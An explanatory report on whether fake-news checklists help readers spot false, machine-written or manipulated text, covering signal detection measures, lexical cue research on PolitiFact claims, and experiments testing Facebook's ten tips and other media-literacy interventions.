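# Fake-news checklists and AI output: whether simple cues help people spot machine-written or manipulated text

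## What a cue checklist is and how its success is measured

A fake-news checklist is a short list of cues or checks that a reader can apply to a story without tools or training. A cue is any feature of a text or image that a reader takes as evidence about it, such as a headline in capitals, a misspelt word or an odd web address. These checklists multiplied after the 2016 US presidential election, when news outlets, libraries and technology companies published advice on recognising invented stories. Readers now also meet text that AI systems have written or altered. Whether the same advice helps with this text depends on what the reader wants to find out about it, and any claim that a checklist works depends on how the tester measures success.

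### Surface cues and source checks

One of the best-known checklists came from Facebook. In *A New Educational Tool Against Misinformation*, Mosseri (2017) announced that the company would show it at the top of the News Feed in 14 countries for a few days. The list has ten tips. The first, in the original wording printed in The Next Web's *Facebook creates 10 commandments for spotting fake news* (2017), warns about catchy headlines in capitals with exclamation points. Later tips, in the version in Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018), cover misspellings and awkward layouts, and then checking whether any other news source has the same story. A month before Facebook's launch, the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) had issued an infographic, *How To Spot Fake News* (2017), with eight steps taken from an article by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org.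 Its steps include searching for the author's name and opening the story's links to see whether they support it.

Capitals and misspellings are surface cues, which the reader can see in the item itself. Searching for other reports is a source check, which requires leaving the item. Facebook's list mixes the two, while the librarians' steps are mostly source checks. The difference matters because a page's author controls its spelling, tone and layout but has far less control over what others have published about it.

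Breakstone, McGrew and colleagues (2018), in the education magazine *Phi Delta Kappan*, describe a website, minimumwage.com, on which the two kinds of check give different results. The site has a sleek design, links to academic research and no spelling errors. It does well on the CRAAP Test, a 25-item library checklist whose initials stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. However, a search for the institute behind the site turns up press reports describing the institute as a front for a public relations firm that works for the food and beverage industry, which opposes a higher minimum wage. When Breakstone and colleagues asked 197 undergraduates whether the site was reliable, and let them search anywhere on the web, only 5% identified the firm. Several students defended the site with the kind of evidence that checklists recommend, such as a recent date or a .org address.

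*Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) describes a study in which ten professional fact-checkers, ten history professors and 25 undergraduates judged information online. The professors and students mostly stayed on the page and examined it. The fact-checkers, who did best, left almost at once and looked up the publisher in new browser tabs, a habit that researchers call lateral reading. Lateral reading takes time and requires a publisher to look up. A chatbot's answer has no "About" page, so a reader who wants to check it against other sources has to look up its individual claims and citations.

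### Three questions about a text

A suspicious reader may want to know whether what a text says is true (veracity), whether a person or a machine produced it (provenance), or whether an AI system's output contains planted falsehoods, slant or covert persuasion (manipulation).

Suppose a town council votes to shorten the library's opening hours. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write an accurate report from the minutes, while a resident with a grudge against the mayor can make up a story about a bribe without any help from a model. If the mayor's office instructs a model to defend the cut, the resulting summary may leave out every objection, and fact-checking won't reveal this because each sentence is correct.

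Veracity and manipulation overlap when someone plants a falsehood, but neither determines the other. Zhou and Zafarani (2020), in *A Survey of Fake News*, classify the field's terms by whether the content is factual and whether someone intends to mislead. They describe cherry-picking as commonly factual and intended to mislead, and misinformation as non-factual whatever the intention. A date that a model gets wrong by accident is therefore misinformation. Provenance is a separate question, because a person or a machine can produce any of these texts.

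A cue transfers when it works for more than one of the three questions. Emotional wording, for example, would transfer from veracity to provenance if it marked both invented news and machine authorship. A cue may not transfer, and it may even point to the opposite conclusion on another question. Misspellings count against a news site, but a reader wondering whether a machine wrote an email might reasonably take them as a sign of a human author.

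A cue can also fail when the question stays the same but the material changes. Zhou and Zafarani list theories from forensic psychology which imply that false accounts differ from true ones in style, length and emotion. They point out that psychologists developed those theories for deceptive statements and testimony, so researchers still had to test whether the differences hold for news. Similarly, veracity cues drawn from human-written news may not hold for text written by a model.

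### Counting hits and false alarms

A fair test of a checklist needs genuine items as well as false ones, and it needs at least two numbers. The easiest test shows people only false stories, gives half of the people the list, and compares how much the two groups believe. Someone who believes nothing would get a perfect score on it. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that this is the wrong test for most purposes.

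The hit rate is the share of false items that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the reader flags. In tests of provenance or manipulation, "machine-made" or "manipulated" replaces "false". These definitions can be reversed, which matters when comparing studies. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) count a hit when someone judges a true statement true, and a false alarm when someone believes a false one.

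Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint stimuli, uses these two rates to measure how well readers tell false items from true ones. It assumes that every item seems suspicious to the reader to some degree. False items seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap because some false stories look fine and some true ones look odd. The reader picks a cut-off and flags every item above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more false items but also flags more true ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the only way to raise the hit rate while reducing the false-alarm rate is to shrink the overlap.

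Discernment is how well the reader separates the two groups, apart from general suspicion. Its standard measure is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell the groups apart. Response bias, the reader's general leaning towards flagging or accepting, is usually measured as c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2, which is negative for a reader who leans towards flagging and positive for one who leans towards accepting. Both formulas assume that the two groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ is not fully independent of response bias.

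Plain accuracy combines how well people can tell items apart with how readily they say yes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from memory research in which two people try to recognise faces. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and so gets 84% right. The other says "seen it" far more readily, with rates of 0.98 and 0.50, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, so their accuracy differs because of where they put the cut-off, not because one has a better memory.

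In a hypothetical example, a reader judges 50 false and 50 true items, reads a set of tips, and then judges another 100 items of the same difficulty.

| | Before the tips | After the tips |
|---|---|---|
| False items flagged | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| True items flagged | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
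| Response bias (c) | 0.14 | −0.42 |

A test with only false items would make the tips look very successful, because the reader now catches 80% of them instead of 60%. But the reader also wrongly flags ten more true stories, so accuracy is unchanged. Discernment rises only slightly. The main change is in c, which moves from a slight leaning towards acceptance to a clear leaning towards flagging, so the tips mostly made the reader more suspicious.

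*A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, cites a reanalysis of experiments with online games that teach players the tricks of disinformation. The games reduced belief in false items, but according to the reanalysis they did so by making players more reluctant to believe anything, true or false. Facebook's tips also lowered belief in both mainstream and false headlines, though more in the false ones. Reluctance is a poor measure of skill. In one experiment the paper describes, people were much more selective about what they would share than about what they would call true, yet their sharing decisions separated true from false no better than chance.

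Added suspicion can still be useful when readers already tell true from false fairly well but accept too much. A stricter cut-off may be what they need, so Gawronski and colleagues do not insist that every intervention raise discernment, only that none lower it. They also point out that the cut-off usually varies, because people accept claims that suit their side more easily than claims that don't. The main argument against relying on suspicion is that true news is far more common on social media than false news, as Guay and colleagues note, so a reader who becomes warier of everything will mainly disbelieve true news.

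Many experiments ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Researchers then often use a simpler measure of discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, do this and add a matching measure of bias. If readers give true stories an average of 0.7 and false stories an average of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), their discernment is 0.5. Their ratings are 0.3 too low for true stories and 0.2 too high for false ones, so they have a bias of 0.1 towards scepticism.

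### Why a sensible cue can still fail

Low discernment can arise because the cues are poor or because readers misuse them, and the two problems call for different remedies. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's mid-twentieth-century lens model distinguishes between them. In this model, cues connect a fact, such as a story being false, to the reader's verdict. Each cue has some real association with the fact, called its cue validity, and the reader gives it some weight as evidence for or against the story. A judgement succeeds only if the cue is valid and the reader uses it in the right direction.

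*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) applied the lens model to people judging whether a speaker is lying, a task they get right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One cue is how much detail an account contains. Lies tend to contain less detail (a correlation of −0.20), and listeners are more likely to judge an account a lie when it has less detail (−0.37). Listeners therefore use the cue in the right direction, but it is only weakly related to lying. If detail were the only link between the speaker's honesty and the listener's verdict, the two would correlate at 0.20 × 0.37, or about 0.07. Even a listener who judged by detail alone, with perfect consistency, could not exceed a correlation of 0.20.

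Across many cues to lying, Hartwig and Bond found that people seldom rely on the wrong signs, but their accuracy is limited because the signs are weak. They also found that people are bad at reporting which signs they use. In surveys across dozens of countries, people name averted eyes as the mark of a liar, but eye contact is only weakly related to the judgments people actually make.

That is discouraging for checklists, because a list can correct how readers use a cue but can't change how often the cue occurs in false texts. The result may not generalize, since most of the evidence comes from students telling lies in laboratories. Pfänder and Altay think news may offer more useful cues. False news tends to be more sensational and more politically slanted than true news, and the outlets people trust least publish more of it.

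For a cue that is either present or absent, the most convenient measure of validity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the cue appears in items a reader should flag than in genuine ones. If 30 of every 100 false stories have a headline in capitals and 10 of every 100 true stories do, the ratio is 3. A cue with a ratio of 1 is worthless, and a ratio below 1 means the cue makes an item more likely to be genuine. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that a story is false before seeing the cue gives the odds after seeing it. Where false and true stories are equally common, a headline in capitals raises the odds from even to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the story is false. Where only one story in twenty is false, the same headline raises the chance to only about 14%, which is a problem for people who check AI output for a living.

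The absence of a cue also has a ratio. In the same example, 70 false stories and 90 true ones have an ordinary headline, which gives a ratio of 0.78. If a story is equally likely to be true or false at the start, an ordinary headline lowers the chance that it is false only from 50% to 44%. A cue can therefore be strong evidence that a story is false even when its absence is very weak evidence that a story is true. Kozyreva and colleagues make a similar point about web addresses, where a strange ending such as .com.co is a reason for distrust but a .gov address doesn't guarantee reliability. They recommend putting the cues that are hardest to fake at the top of any list.

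Finding several cues together helps less than it seems to. A reader can multiply the ratios of two cues only if the cues occur independently within each group. Capitals and exclamation points often appear in the same headline, so seeing both may add little to seeing one. Facebook's software for finding false news uses many signals, including users' reports and the wording of comments, and sends doubtful posts to human fact-checkers. Antonia Woodford, a Facebook product manager, said "There are no clean signals about false news" in the company's account of the system, which is on the same page as the ten tips.

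## A three-cue checklist for fake news and what its data show

Most of the librarians' steps require an internet connection, and Facebook's ten tips are a lot to remember. In *Seeing Through Misinformation*, Choy and Chong (2018) proposed a shorter framework, LeSiE, with three surface cues that a lay reader can look for in a headline without calculating anything: lexical structure (the mix of word types), simplicity and emotion. The warning signs in the final checklist are strong positive or negative words, the "length of the title in terms of number of letters", and heavy use of verbs, adjectives, names or numbers. Choy and Chong tested these cues on more than 11,000 fact-checked items and published enough detail to estimate how much most of the cues could help a reader.

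### Why a lie might show in its wording

The simplicity cue comes from research on lying. In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues reasoned that inventing a story takes mental effort, which leaves liars less capacity for qualifications. Liars should therefore use fewer words such as "but", "except" and "without", which mark what did not happen or does not belong, and more simple verbs of motion such as "walk" and "go". The researchers also expected liars to use more negative words, such as "hate" and "worthless", out of guilt, and to say "I" and "my" less often to distance themselves from the lie.

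Newman and colleagues tested this on 568 samples of speech and writing from 287 students. In three of their five studies, students argued for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, either speaking on video, typing or writing by hand. In another, students described people they liked and people they disliked, both truthfully and as if they felt the opposite. In the last, the researchers had half of the students take a dollar from a book and told all of them to deny taking it. A word-counting program calculated the percentage of words in each sample that fell into each of 29 categories. The researchers then built a prediction rule from four studies, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had used each study as the test.

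The rules correctly classified 59%, 59% and 67% of the samples in the abortion studies, but only 53% for the descriptions of friends and 48% for the mock theft, which is no better than guessing. The paper's overall figure of 61% is probably a little high, because it comes from a rule fitted to all five studies and scored on the same samples. Human judges who read the abortion statements were right 52% of the time.

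Some cues were much stronger than others. Newman and colleagues measured the strength of each cue with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Words like "but" and "except" were more common in true accounts, with a d of 0.54. Negative emotion words were more common in lies, but their d of 0.15 was the smallest among the five cues in the final rule. In the study of friends, they were instead more common in the true accounts.

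In *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (2015), Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled 44 studies that used software to look for cues of this kind. Liars showed more signs of mental effort and more negative emotion, but the overall effect was small and varied with the type of event and the liar's motivation.

Fake news differs from what these experiments tested. A student in a laboratory has to improvise, while someone fabricating a story has time to revise it, and Choy and Chong accept that this makes the deception less likely to show. Many people who pass on a falsehood also believe it, so they have no lie to hide. Because the theory is about people who lie, it makes no prediction about machine-written text.

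Choy and Chong instead base their argument for the emotion cue on studies in which arousing content attracted more readers and spread faster. Reali (2025), in *Fake News are Easier, More Emotional and Less Complex*, applies similar reasoning to simple wording, since fabricators want text that people take in easily and repeat. But honest journalists want readers too, so simple and emotional wording may indicate that a text was written to spread, whether or not it is true.

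### The test on PolitiFact's ratings

Choy and Chong collected 11,523 items from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site whose editors rate claims on six levels, from "true" down to "pants on fire", which is for absurd falsehoods. They call the items headlines, but many are claims by politicians. Wang (2017) compiled 12,836 statements from the same site for *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, averaging about 18 words each. One is Nancy Pelosi's claim that everybody would have lower rates under the health care law. Another, about senators pledging to abolish food stamps, came from a satirical website, and more than 115,000 social media users passed it on. An item can therefore get the worst rating even if nobody who spread it lied.

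The wording is not always the speaker's either. *Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) uses 10,483 PolitiFact statements, of which only 4,366 are direct quotes. The rest are presumably paraphrases, and if so, a word count partly measures the fact-checkers' style.

For emotion, Choy and Chong scored each item with two dictionaries of positive and negative words. One was the Loughran-McDonald dictionary, which its makers developed for company reports, and the other was QDAP. For simplicity they used the Coleman-Liau index, which estimates the US school grade a text requires:

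grade = 0.0588L − 0.296S − 15.8

Here L is the number of letters per 100 words and S the number of sentences per 100 words. Choy and Chong argued that most headlines are not sentences, so S can be ignored and only the average number of letters per word matters. Readers using their checklist, however, look at the total number of letters in the title. For lexical structure, Choy and Chong used software to label each word, then calculated the share of adjectives, names, numbers, verbs and modal verbs such as "could".

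They then compared the six ratings with Tukey's test, which checks all 15 pairs of groups and adjusts for the number of comparisons. Each pair gets a p-value, the probability that at least one pair would show a gap that large or larger if all the groups had the same true average. The table counts the pairs with p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Measure | Pairs separated, of 15 | p-value for "pants on fire" against "true" |
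|---|---|---|
| Emotion, Loughran-McDonald | 4 | 0.002 |
| Emotion, QDAP | 0 | 0.144 |
| Coleman-Liau index | 5 | 0.017 |
| Modal verbs | 4 | 0.013 |
| Verbs | 9 | below 0.001 |
| Adjectives | 10 | below 0.001 |
| Names | 12 | below 0.001 |
| Numbers | 12 | below 0.001 |

The Loughran-McDonald dictionary separated "true" from every lower rating except "mostly true". QDAP separated none of the ratings, so the evidence for the emotion cue depends on the choice of word list. The readability index separated the top two ratings from the other four only at the looser threshold of 0.10. At 0.05, it did not separate "half true" from either of the top two. Word types did much better. Verbs divided the scale into its upper and lower halves, and names and numbers separated most of the individual ratings.

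However, the tables contain only p-values, not averages, so they show that the share of verbs differs between true and false claims but not which group has more. "Preponderance" implies that false claims have more, but the published results don't support that. The title-length cue doesn't specify whether a long or a short title is suspicious. The checklist also gives no threshold, so a reader can't know how many adjectives are too many in an 18-word claim. Choy and Chong never used the cues to sort items and count the mistakes, and they never gave the list to human readers, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown.

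The lack of a stated direction matters most for numbers. Rashkin and colleagues compared trusted news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda, and found numbers less than half as often in the unreliable articles as in the trusted news. If fake headlines follow the same pattern, a reader who treats numbers as a warning will suspect the wrong stories. The word "I" was about twice as common in the unreliable articles, the reverse of what Newman and colleagues found in students' lies. Rashkin and colleagues suggest this is because editors at reputable outlets remove personal language.

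### From a difference in averages to a reader's accuracy

Even if we knew the direction of the difference, a small p-value would not show that a cue is useful. It is evidence that two averages differ, and with thousands of items a test can detect a very small difference. A reader judging a single headline needs to know how much the two groups overlap.

The signal detection model, with its two equally wide normal curves, works for a cue such as the share of verbs as well as for a reader's suspicion. If false and true items are equally common, the best cut-off for a reader who has only this cue is halfway between the two averages, d/2 from each, which gives

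best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, while a d of 0.2 allows 54%, 0.5 allows 60%, and 1.0 allows 69%.

Choy and Chong do not report d, but their p-values and group sizes are enough for an estimate. The estimates that follow are new calculations, not results from their paper. Each p-value in Tukey's test corresponds to a statistic q, and for groups of n₁ and n₂ items

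d = (q/√2) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With six groups of this size, the p-value of 0.002 for the Loughran-McDonald dictionary corresponds to a q of about 5.4. There are 955 "pants on fire" items and 1,845 "true" ones, so d is about 3.8 × 0.04, or 0.15. The best possible accuracy is 53%, for a reader who scores words as consistently as software and knows the ideal cut-off. Such a reader would flag 53% of the false items and 47% of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.13. If one story in twenty is false, a flag would raise the chance that a story is false from 5% to 5.6%.

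The same method gives a d of about 0.13 for the readability index. Most word types need an extra step, because Choy and Chong print the p-values for comparing the two extreme ratings as 0.000. Adding up the gaps between closer ratings, assuming they all run in the same direction, gives a d of about 0.24 for verbs and for adjectives and 0.36 for numbers. The d for names can't be estimated this way and may be higher. These figures are rough, because many short claims contain no numbers and a normal curve describes such counts badly.

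| Cue | Material | Estimated d | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | PolitiFact, extreme ratings | 0.36 | 57% |
| Verbs or adjectives | PolitiFact, extreme ratings | 0.24 | 55% |
| Emotion (Loughran-McDonald) | PolitiFact, extreme ratings | 0.15 | 53% |
| Coleman-Liau index | PolitiFact, extreme ratings | 0.13 | 53% |
| Prepositions | Spanish news sentences | 0.20 | 54% |
| Letters per word | Spanish news sentences | 0.08 | 52% |
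| Extreme emotional words | Spanish news sentences | 0.04 | 51% |

If the five PolitiFact cues in the table were independent, a reader who combined them with perfect weights would be right about 60% of the time. They are not independent, because a claim with more numbers has less room for verbs. The comparison also leaves out the four middle ratings, which cover three-quarters of the items and are harder to tell apart.

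The rows on Spanish news apply the same conversion to Reali's results, which include the direction of each difference. She compared 6,381 sentences from fake stories with 9,229 from true ones. The fake sentences had shorter words, fewer prepositions and slightly more extreme emotional words, as the theory implies. Averaging over the eight or so sentences of a typical fake story would raise the best accuracy for prepositions to about 61% if the sentences were independent. The real gain is probably smaller because one person usually writes the whole story, and few people count prepositions as they read.

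Cues may be more useful for judging a single, familiar speaker. *A personal model of trumpery* (2018) compares Donald Trump's factually correct and incorrect tweets. The incorrect tweets were much less positive in tone, averaging 44 on the text-analysis software's scale against 69 for the correct ones. They were also longer, at 44 words against 32, and had a slightly smaller share of long words. Unlike a general checklist, which has to work for everyone, a model fitted to one politician can take account of how he normally writes.

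Software that used all the words in a PolitiFact claim did not do much better than these estimates suggest. Wang's best text-only program chose the correct rating out of six 27.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common rating. Rashkin and colleagues merged the ratings into two groups and measured F1, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the target group. Their best programs reached an average F1 of 0.56 over the two groups. A coin toss would score about 0.49, given the proportions of true and false claims on the site.

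### What style does reveal

Short claims may contain too little text to judge by style. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) gave style a better chance by testing it on 1,627 full articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked. The articles came from nine publishers: three mainstream, three hyperpartisan left and three hyperpartisan right. The software used ten readability scores, including Coleman-Liau, along with word types, specialised dictionaries and features such as the share of quoted words, so it had versions of all three LeSiE cues and many more. The researchers always tested it on publishers absent from its training data, so that it could not succeed by recognising a publisher's house style.

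Classifying articles by writing style identified hyperpartisan ones with an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for calling every article hyperpartisan. The same approach failed to identify fake news, which the researchers defined as articles that were mostly false or a mixture of true and false. They tested this only on articles from partisan publishers, because the mainstream ones had published almost nothing false. The F1 was 0.46, while calling every article fake would have scored 0.56. Accuracy was 55%, below the 61% from calling every article real.

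This helps explain why other studies report more success. If the false articles come from partisan sites and the true ones from newspapers, a program can score well by recognising the type of publisher. Potthast and colleagues raise a similar objection to Horne and Adali's 2017 study, which reported relatively high accuracy on two sets of only 70 articles each, labelled by source. Rashkin and colleagues saw the effect in their own results, where a program for sorting news into trusted, satire, hoax and propaganda scored 0.91 on sources it had trained on and 0.65 on new ones.

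Recognising a partisan publisher is still useful. Excluding items with no factual content, 19% of the articles in Potthast and colleagues' collection were fake, compared with 39% of the hyperpartisan ones. A reader who could spot every hyperpartisan article by its style would therefore have good reason to check those first, but would be wrong about 61% of them if they dismissed them all as fake. Potthast and colleagues recommend using style as a filter to direct human fact-checkers to likely sources of fake news.

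Emotional wording is also normal in some accurate journalism, such as celebrity news. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) had four language models classify genuine articles as real or fake from their text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 mislabelled entertainment stories as fake more often than hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a hard-news style changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently. In a sample of the errors, the models tended to treat claims about private life as impossible to verify and entertainment reporting as a less trustworthy kind of journalism.

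## What checklists do for untrained readers of false news

Wording cues like those on Choy and Chong's list are weak evidence about a short claim, but readers can also use their general knowledge, recognise some publishers and look things up. A checklist is useful only if it improves on what they already do, so the starting point is how well they judge news without one.

### How readers manage on their own

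Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 papers in which people rated the accuracy of true and false news without help, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. True news got the higher average rating in 298 of 303 comparisons, and the average gap was 1.12 standard deviations. In some of the studies, they had each participant's ratings, and about 80% of those people rated true items above false ones, so most readers already have some skill.

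Readers tended to err towards doubt, underrating true news by 0.32 standard deviations more than they overrated false news. They separated true from false about equally well whether or not a story suited their political side, but they rated unwelcome stories, both true and false, as less accurate. A tip that only adds suspicion therefore strengthens the average reader's bias towards doubt.

This baseline depends on which stories the researchers chose. Most studies took their false items from fact-checking sites. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and participants rated them soon afterwards. Those participants, 10,170 Americans in all, were worse at telling true from false, and they believed too much instead of too little. Readers are therefore probably worse at judging a new, unchecked story than the overall average suggests.

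### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

The best-known test of a checklist, *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), used Facebook's ten tips. The researchers surveyed 4,907 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections and showed the tips to a randomly chosen part of the sample. Everyone then rated eight headlines, laid out as Facebook posts, on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". Four came from mainstream outlets, two were false, and two were hyperpartisan, meaning factual but slanted.

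People who had not seen the tips rated false headlines as accurate 32% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had. Belief in mainstream headlines also fell, from 57% to 55%. (One sentence in the paper describes these figures as the share who disbelieved mainstream news, but the regression results fit only if they are the share who believed it.) Discernment, the gap between the average ratings of mainstream and false headlines, grew from about 0.55 to 0.70 points on the four-point scale, which Guess and colleagues describe as a 26.5% improvement.

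The researchers tested six adapted tips in India during the 2019 general election. Among 3,273 Hindi speakers recruited online, most of them graduates, belief in false headlines fell from 49% to 44% and belief in mainstream ones from 63% to 60%. Among 3,744 people whom interviewers visited in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, the tips had no measurable effect. Only 11% of that group used WhatsApp, so most had little practice with online headlines.

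Many people absorbed little of the tips. Among those who saw them, 66% of the American sample but only 28% of the Indian online sample could correctly answer questions about their content. Guess and colleagues estimate that the tips lowered the rating of false headlines by 0.30 points for the Americans who absorbed them, compared with 0.20 points for all the Americans who saw them.

It is less clear what those readers learned. In the American data, the tips lowered ratings most for headlines that people without the tips already found implausible (correlation 0.79). This suggests that the tips made people act more firmly on doubts they would have had anyway. In the Indian online sample, the correlation was close to zero, so doubt seems to have risen for headlines whether or not they looked plausible. The experiment tested the tips together, so it cannot show whether the advice on capitals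 and misspellings contributed anything.

Guess and colleagues used browsing records from some of their American participants to account for how much more true news than false news people read. They estimated that the tips would raise the share of stories people judge correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%, and cut the share of stories that are dubious but believed from 6.1% to 4.9%. This is a small but real benefit from a list that takes a minute to read. They found no measurable change in how often people visited false news sites.

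### When tips add doubt without adding skill

A different list did worse on cancer news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* (Lyons, King and Kaphingst, 2024) compared Facebook's tips with a shortened version of BOAST, a set of tips from a cancer charity. The BOAST tips warn against health stories that are biased, overblown, amateur, sales-focused or "too early to be useful". The study showed 1,200 Americans one of the lists or neither. Half of them then rated the accuracy of 18 real cancer headlines, twelve accurate and six inaccurate, and the other half said whether they would share them.

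Both lists cut belief in the inaccurate headlines from 28% to 23%. Facebook's tips left belief in the accurate headlines at 57%, but the health tips lowered it to 49%. The table converts these results and those of Guess and colleagues into discernment (d′) and response bias (c). A headline counts as flagged if a reader rated it "not very" or "not at all" accurate. The conversions were calculated for this report from rounded percentages, so small differences between rows mean little.

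| Readers | False headlines flagged | True headlines flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, no tips | 68% | 43% | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| US, Facebook's tips | 76% | 45% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| India online, no tips | 51% | 37% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| India online, adapted tips | 56% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| US cancer news, no tips | 72% | 43% | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| US cancer news, Facebook's tips | 77% | 43% | 0.92 | −0.28 |
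| US cancer news, health tips | 77% | 51% | 0.71 | −0.38 |

Every list made readers more suspicious, as measured by a lower c. Facebook's tips also improved discernment in the American samples, although in Lyons and colleagues' own test the improvement for cancer news fell just short of statistical significance. The health tips increased suspicion the most but did not improve discernment.

Lyons and colleagues suspect that the warning about research that is "too early to be useful" led readers to mark down accurate headlines. Several of those headlines reported promising early studies, such as one on a blood test that could speed up treatment, and a reader who applied the tip properly would rate them lower. If that is what happened, readers were judging whether the research was useful to patients, when the researchers had asked whether the headlines were accurate.

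Facebook's tips had a clearer effect on sharing. The proportion of people willing to share inaccurate cancer headlines fell from 23% to 14%, while for accurate headlines it fell from 28% to 24%. What people already believed about cancer mattered more than either list. Readers with more false beliefs about its causes were much worse at telling accurate headlines from inaccurate ones, though they also gained most from the tips.

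Tips for spotting false news don't always make readers doubt true news as well. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* reports an experiment in the Netherlands and Belgium that compared messages about fake news, messages about reliable news and a mixture of the two. All three made people more critical of false articles without lowering trust in accurate ones, and the mixed message also raised belief in the accurate articles. A list that describes trustworthy reporting may therefore avoid the problem seen with the health tips.

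### Whether the effect lasts

Later papers conflict on whether researchers have shown that the benefit of tips lasts. Lyons and colleagues write that the improvement from Facebook's tips appears to last several weeks. Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026), in *Rhyme or reason*, cite a meta-analysis as showing that experiments with such non-interactive advice had measured only immediate effects.

In the original study, Guess and colleagues surveyed 4,283 of the Americans again after a median of 20 days. People who had seen the tips still gave false headlines lower ratings, but the difference had shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08 points. The gain in discernment was about a third of its original size and still statistically significant. In India, neither sample showed a reliable effect in the second survey.

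Even the American result may overstate what people remembered of the tips. They had already rated half of the second survey's headlines in the first survey, so some may have repeated their earlier ratings. The Indian surveys used new headlines the second time, which is a harder test. But fewer than half of the online participants in India returned, so a small lasting effect there would have been hard to detect.

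In a Hungarian study, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, participants rated fake political news as less accurate than a control group did four weeks after a media-literacy exercise (d = 0.27), and their ratings of real news were unchanged. The gain in discernment was statistically significant (d = 0.21), but the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about four to one. The evidence for lower belief in fake news is stronger, with a Bayes factor favouring an effect by almost nine to one.

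### One rule instead of ten

Dobber and colleagues think that the effect of checklists fades because few people scrolling through a feed will recall ten tips, let alone carry them out. They replaced the list with a single rule that rhymes in Dutch, "Voelt het raar? Dan is het niet waar!" ("Does it feel odd? Then it is not true!"). In the accompanying text, they told readers to trust their sense of what to expect. For example, a climate scientist who denies climate change should feel odd, but one who worries about it should not.

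In June 2024, Dutch adults saw either this rule, a conventional list of three checks, or an article about Formula 1 racing. They then judged seven posts, four of them false. The group with the rule got 4.77 right on average, compared with 4.43 for the list and 4.40 for the racing article. The rule's advantage over the racing article was statistically significant, but its advantage over the list fell just short of significance. Two days later, on seven new posts, the rule group averaged 4.07 and the list group 4.02.

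The new posts may have been harder, and Dobber and colleagues did not retest the control group, so the drop does not prove that people forgot the rule. But any advantage the rule had over the list was gone. Five of the seven posts in the second session were false, so a reader who rejected everything would have scored 5, well above either group. The original gain is also hard to interpret because the researchers report only the total number of correct answers, which could have risen through better discernment or greater suspicion. They also counted "I am not sure" as a wrong answer, so people could score higher just by giving a definite answer more often.

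The idea behind the Dutch rule is sensible. The Americans in Guess and colleagues' study who saw no tips had a d′ of 0.64, well above the 0.36 estimated earlier for the strongest wording cue on PolitiFact. The materials differ, but these readers were probably judging mostly by whether a claim fitted what they already knew. The Dutch rule, however, treats this impression as proof, and true claims can sound odd. One true post in the second session reported that Elon Musk's company had implanted a chip in a person's head. And to someone with many false beliefs about cancer, an accurate headline may feel wrong.

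A single rule can work much better when it rests on a good cue. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether others were lying by using only the best cue, which was how detailed the accounts were. They had people ignore the other cues because people don't give each cue the right weight, so a weak one can distract them from a strong one.

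In two of nine studies, 338 people judged handwritten statements about what the writers had been doing. Those who could use any cue rated truthful and deceptive statements almost the same (d = 0.06), while those who rated only the amount of detail gave the truthful ones much higher scores (d = 1.11). The choice of cue also mattered in another study, where people rated interviews on video: detail separated lies from truths very well (d = 1.73), but averted eyes did so poorly (d = 0.21).

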